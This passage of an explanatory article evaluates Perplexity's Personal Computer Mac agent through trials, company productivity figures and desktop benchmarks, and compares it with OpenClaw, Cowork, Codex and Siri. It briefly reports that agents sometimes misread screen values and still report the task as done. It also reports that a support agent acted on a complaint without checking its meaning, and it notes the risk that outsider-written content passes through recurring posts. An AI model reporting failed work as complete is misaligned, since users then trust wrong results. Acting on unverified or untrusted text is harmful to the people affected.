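Permission given for the rest of a conversation also covers recurring tasks. In Perplexity's example, the agent collects calendar and sales information every Monday and posts a summary to Slack under a permission the user has already given. The user may have read the first summary carefully before allowing it, but the agent can post later ones without asking again, even though they contain new information, some of it possibly written by outsiders. For a channel that customers can read, approving each post separately is safer.

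## How well it works, and how it compares with rival Mac agents

No known published test measures how often Personal Computer finishes the jobs Perplexity advertised. The available evidence consists of Perplexity's demonstrations, a few trials by users and reviewers, and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one).

A company demonstration shows that the product did something at least once, under conditions the company chose. A reviewer's trial can also reveal failures, delays and costs, but one person's week of use is too little to establish a failure rate. Benchmarks can measure that rate, but the published ones test AI models alone or inside other companies' agent software, while Personal Computer adds its own orchestrator, subagents and tools to whichever model it uses.

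### Demonstrations and hands-on trials

Perplexity's introductory video in March showed requests for an interactive educational guide and "a podcast about whales", according to a news report on europe.pub. Neither needs a file on the user's Mac, and a whale podcast has no correct version to compare it with. The to-do list and the messy folder, which Engadget described as use cases Perplexity suggested in April, would make better tests of the Mac release because a tester could, for example, count the misfiled documents.

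The most detailed trials cover the cloud product. *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week* (Ahmed, 2026), from March, evaluates it as a possible $200-a-month purchase. On the second day, the agent used eleven subagents at once to research competitors in three markets and delivered an interactive dashboard while Ahmed made coffee. It did much worse with an ambiguous request, spending hundreds of credits on the wrong interpretation. It never asked a clarifying question during the week.

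At the price Perplexity published in September, hundreds of credits are worth a few dollars, so the wasted time may have been the bigger loss. The complaint is also partly out of date, because Perplexity added plan previews in May and the agent was asking clarifying questions by June.

Karo, the newsletter writer who used up 45,000 credits, has tried the product for longer. On launch night in February, when only Max subscribers had access, the cloud agent produced two small apps, four packets of research and an automation by dawn. After nine months of near-daily use, Karo (2026), in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, gave it 7.5 out of 10 overall:

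| Category | Score out of 10 | Karo's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning research into a finished product | 9 | Parallel subagents, cited sources and usable files |
| Building small apps and dashboards | 7 | Quick first versions, but expensive attempts to deploy them |
| Recurring work | 7 | It works, but someone has to check the runs |
| Privacy and security | 7 | A local Mac mode, but the default settings let Perplexity retain data |
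| Predictable costs | 5 | The cost of a task still varies widely |

None of these categories covers how well the agent handles files and apps on a Mac. Karo does mention one disadvantage for Mac users, which is that the desktop apps still lacked Effort Mode in November.

A July review tested the Mac agent. AInauten's *I gave Perplexity's agentic AI 5 complex tasks*, a short notice about the review, reports that the results impressed the reviewer, who would use the agent again. The notice does not give the five tasks, the subscription or the credits used. Both Pro and Max subscribers had access by July, so the reviewer could have been on either plan. The tasks may have involved local files, or only research that the cloud product could have done just as well. AInauten cautioned that one review is little evidence of how the agent handles long runs, logins and failures, and suggested that small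 teams start with work where a mistake would do little harm.

AppleInsider wrote in April that it had started evaluating Perplexity Computer and would discuss it "very soon", but it does not appear to have published the result.

Another report of a request on the Mac itself comes from a reader's comment on *Perplexity Personal Computer* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the launch. The reader jokingly asked the agent to make the Mac fart, and it played "a horrendous sound" that did not resemble a fart. The agent could evidently play audio on the Mac, but it either did not check the result or could not judge it.

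The same post quotes John Gordon, whose content in Perplexity disappeared. He suspected that the company's AI support agent had treated a complaint as a request for action, and he found that the automated restore did not work well. If he is right, the fault lay in customer support and not in the Mac agent, but the support agent still made the mistake Ahmed had complained about by acting on a sentence without checking what the writer meant.

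### Perplexity's productivity figures

When Perplexity offered the cloud agent to businesses in March, it cited results from its own staff. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks*, the company studied more than 16,000 queries, which it said it had measured against benchmarks used by institutions such as McKinsey, Harvard and MIT. Perplexity estimated that the agent had done 3.25 years of work in four weeks and saved about $1.6 million in labour costs.

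The comparison is therefore with an estimate of what people would have needed, and the published summary mentions no group of employees who did the same tasks without the agent. It also gives no rule for converting a query into hours. The totals allow a rough reconstruction, which depends on what Perplexity meant by a year:

| Meaning of "3.25 years" | Total hours | Time saved per query | Value of an hour |
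|---|---|---|---|
| Working years of 2,080 hours | 6,760 | 25 minutes | $237 |
| Calendar years, counting every hour | 28,470 | 1 hour 47 minutes | $56 |

Either way, the average query saved about $100. The second hourly value is much closer to ordinary office pay, so Perplexity may have converted the total hours into calendar years. If it meant working years, it valued its employees' time at a very high hourly rate.

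Without the agent, people might never have done some of that labour. An employee might request a dashboard out of curiosity because asking takes a minute, and the calculation would still count the hours as saved. Such an estimate also needs to subtract the time people spend checking and correcting the results.

The figures describe the cloud product, not the Mac release, which came about five weeks later. They don't measure how well an agent renames files or operates Mail.

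In June a larger study compared Perplexity Computer with Perplexity's ordinary search product. Three of its four authors worked for the company, as PPC Land pointed out. They found 10,000 pairs of nearly identical requests that the same people had sent to both products, which is a sound way to avoid comparing hard tasks with easy ones. They reported that the agent reduced average task time from 269 minutes to 36.

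However, the 269 minutes are a modelled estimate. The authors assumed that a person using search would do every step other than research by hand, and estimated how long each step would take. They measured quality by whether users repeated a request, corrected the answer or reported an error in their next message, which happened on 1.3% of queries to the agent and 2.9% of queries to search. This measure counts users as satisfied when they miss an error, such as a designer who does not notice that the agent has mislabelled the current contract.

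The study covered the 90 days from 27 February, so it overlaps with the first weeks of the Mac release. But it compares the agent with a search product, which people don't use for tasks like organizing their Downloads folder.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a study by researchers with no product to sell, also found large time savings. Agents finished work 88% to 97% faster than people and cost at least 90% less, but they produced worse work and sometimes fabricated information. According to PPC Land, the same study found that people who handed work over to AI were 17.7% slower once they had checked the results. Today's models are far better than those of 2025, so the gap in quality is probably smaller now, but users still need to check an agent's emails before they go to clients.

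### What the benchmarks measure

The largest benchmark on macOS shows how researchers score an agent without relying on anyone's impression. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MacAgentBench*, wrote 169 basic tasks and varied the names, dates and wording of each to make 676. The tasks use 25 applications, including Notes, Keynote and email. Each attempt follows the same procedure:

1. The test software starts a fresh virtual Mac and sets it up, for example by creating the files the task needs.
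2. The agent receives the instruction and works until it reports that it has finished or reaches 50 steps.
3. A script checks the final state of the Mac against the expected result.
4. The software discards the virtual Mac, so that nothing carries over into the next task.

If the task is to create a calendar and add three events, the script checks for the calendar and each event. An agent that creates the calendar but adds only two events passes three of the four checks. It scores 0.75 for partial progress but fails the task.

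Fu and colleagues also record how often an agent succeeds on all four of four attempts, which matters for recurring work. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all four only about 41% of the time.

The paper's most useful result for judging Personal Computer comes from testing one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in three kinds of agent software. With only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, it completed 39.2% of the tasks. In AgentS3, a system in which several agents work together, it completed 66.9%. In OpenClaw, which could also run commands and scripts, it completed 73.7%.

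OpenClaw owed its lead mainly to skills, which are prepared instructions for particular jobs. With most models, it did worse than the screenshot version on tasks that no skill covered. Perplexity's cloud agent also used Claude Opus 4.6 to plan tasks in February, but none of these three scores applies to Perplexity's product, which has its own tools and instructions and could score above or below all of them.

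The software around a model also affects the cost. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, one of the orchestrators Perplexity offered in April, on 28 MacAgentBench tasks that require using windows and buttons. The model completed 24 tasks at an average cost of $1.49 with one set of tools, and 25 at $0.72 with another. The one-task difference could easily be chance, but the second set of tools halved the cost. With that set, half of the agent's calls went through macOS's accessibility system, which Personal Computer also requests permission to use.

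Most other desktop results come from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on Linux, and its successors. OSWorld's maintainers repaired faulty tasks in 2025 and named the corrected edition OSWorld-Verified. In August, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reported that an agent from the Chinese company Shizai had set a new highest score on the OSWorld leaderboard. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and uses AI judges to check whether the agent meets each one. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) covers a newer test of multi-step work.

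*Qwen-CUA* (2026) ran MacAgentBench on 30 real Mac minis. The most recent result comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), which tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint.

| Benchmark | Model or agent | Score | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Shizai's agent | 90.2% | August |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | September |
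| OSWorld-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | September |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Sai, from the company Simular | 73% | August |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.57% | August |
| MacAgentBench | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 73.7% | June |
| MacAgentBench | Qwen-CUA | 69.2% | August |
| 28 MacAgentBench tasks | GPT-5.4 with the better tools | 89.3% | October |
| 52 browser office tasks | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | December |

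Scores on different benchmarks are not comparable, because some benchmarks have much harder tasks. Scores can also contain errors. Qwen-CUA's developers found that the official script gave it no credit for 12 clock tasks it had apparently done correctly. Counting those would raise its total from 69.2% to 71%.

*Qwen-CUA* also shows why a to-do list is hard for an agent. The model completed 81% of the multimedia tasks but only 58.6% of those that involved several apps. Replying to Priya after checking the calendar also takes more than one app.

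Cross took Sai's 73% to mean that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without a person. That conclusion is too generous, because the user doesn't know in advance which quarter will fail. Someone has to check every result, unless the agent reliably reports its own failures.

So far agents don't do that well. The best models in the December test clicked and typed almost without error, but they sometimes misread a value on the screen and usually reported the work as done anyway. If an agent comparing desk prices reads £389 as £339, it will finish the task and recommend the wrong purchase. Such mistakes are now rare with the best models, but they are hard to notice because the rest of the answer looks right.

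Artificial Analysis found that models given code tools instead of a browser scored two to three points higher, at a third to half the cost. An agent that can read a spreadsheet file directly doesn't need to interpret a picture of it. Personal Computer can open local files, so it should have the same advantage when the document is in a connected folder.

A script that checks only the computer's final state also misses much that matters to the user. It can confirm that a calendar contains three events, but it would not normally detect that the agent opened a private letter during the task.

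### OpenClaw, Claude Cowork, Codex and Siri in April

On the day Perplexity released Personal Computer, OpenAI added computer use to its coding agent, Codex, letting it operate other Mac apps. Anthropic already offered Claude Cowork, which applies the methods of its coding agent to office work. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had made the Mac mini popular for running such agents. The table compares what each offered in mid-April.

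| Product | Where the model runs | What it can reach | Choice of models | Remote control | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Computer | Mostly Perplexity's cloud and its suppliers' | Local files, Mac apps, Comet and connectors | More than 20, from several companies | iPhone | $200 a month |
| OpenClaw | A provider's servers or the user's own machine | Whatever the user allows, including commands and scripts | Almost any | Messaging apps | Free software, plus the cost of the model |
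| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's cloud | Chosen folders, connectors, the browser and, in preview, Mac apps | Claude only | Phone, through Dispatch | From $20 a month |
| Codex | OpenAI's cloud | Code, files and, from 16 April, Mac apps | OpenAI's models | Coding tasks in OpenAI's cloud | With ChatGPT plans; Plus cost $20 a month |
| Siri and Apple Intelligence | The Mac and Apple's servers | Actions that Apple and app developers have built in | Apple's, with ChatGPT as an option | None for multi-step work on a Mac | With the Mac |

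OpenClaw was the closest rival in purpose. When Perplexity launched its cloud agent in February, Fortune described it as "an OpenClaw for everyone else". Once Perplexity's agent could also work on the user's own machine, its main advantage over OpenClaw was convenience. OpenClaw users set it up, connect a model and maintain the installation themselves, while Perplexity subscribers install an app.

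Many people were evidently willing to pay for that. Sacra's investor research report, *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, estimates that Perplexity's annualised revenue rose 50% in March, after the cloud agent launched, and reached $500 million in April. Those sales reflect demand, much of it from before the Mac release, and do not show how well the product works.

As of December 2026, OpenClaw still suits people who want to inspect the code or choose any model. Perplexity's fully local mode has removed one of OpenClaw's advantages, but only for people whose Macs have enough memory to run it.

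Paying ten times as much for Personal Computer was harder to justify when the alternative was Claude Cowork. Engadget noted that Anthropic had already advertised Cowork for organising messy folders. In April, subscribers to either product would usually have had a Claude model planning the work. For the extra $180 a month, Perplexity added models from other companies and a large allowance of credits. In March, AppleInsider had called Personal Computer "a massive extension" of Cowork's concept, but strongly recommended that average Mac users do considerable research before trying such an agent.

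The price gap lasted three weeks, until Pro subscribers got Personal Computer. According to Karo, Perplexity has also included some weekly agent use in the Pro plan since 9 November. The choice between the two now depends mainly on whether a person wants models from several companies and the option of local processing. Someone happy with Claude has less reason to switch.

OpenAI's Codex began as a tool for programmers, and in April it was a natural choice for people who also wanted help with code. Perplexity's product was easier to understand for tasks such as handling a folder of invoices or replying to a friend, because the company had designed it around them. OpenAI has since done more to support everyday tasks like these with its iMessage plugin for ChatGPT.

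A Perplexity subscriber can already assign work to some of OpenAI's models. Karo reported that by November, Perplexity Computer and OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots could pass tasks to each other. People who pay for both can now start a job in one and finish it in the other.

Siri was much more limited in April. It could set a reminder or run a shortcut the user had prepared, but it could not read a to-do list and work through it. AppleInsider wrote that Apple sets tighter boundaries and prefers to process data on the device, while Perplexity's agent has deeper access and runs continuously. For a user who only wants to add an entry to a calendar, Apple's approach is less risky and requires no extra subscription.

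Apple has since introduced a new assistant, Siri AI. According to MacStories headlines from the autumn, it runs on the Apple TV 4K, the HomePod mini 2 and HomeView, a display for controlling home devices. None of these is a Mac, so the headlines don't show whether Siri AI can do Personal Computer's work on one.
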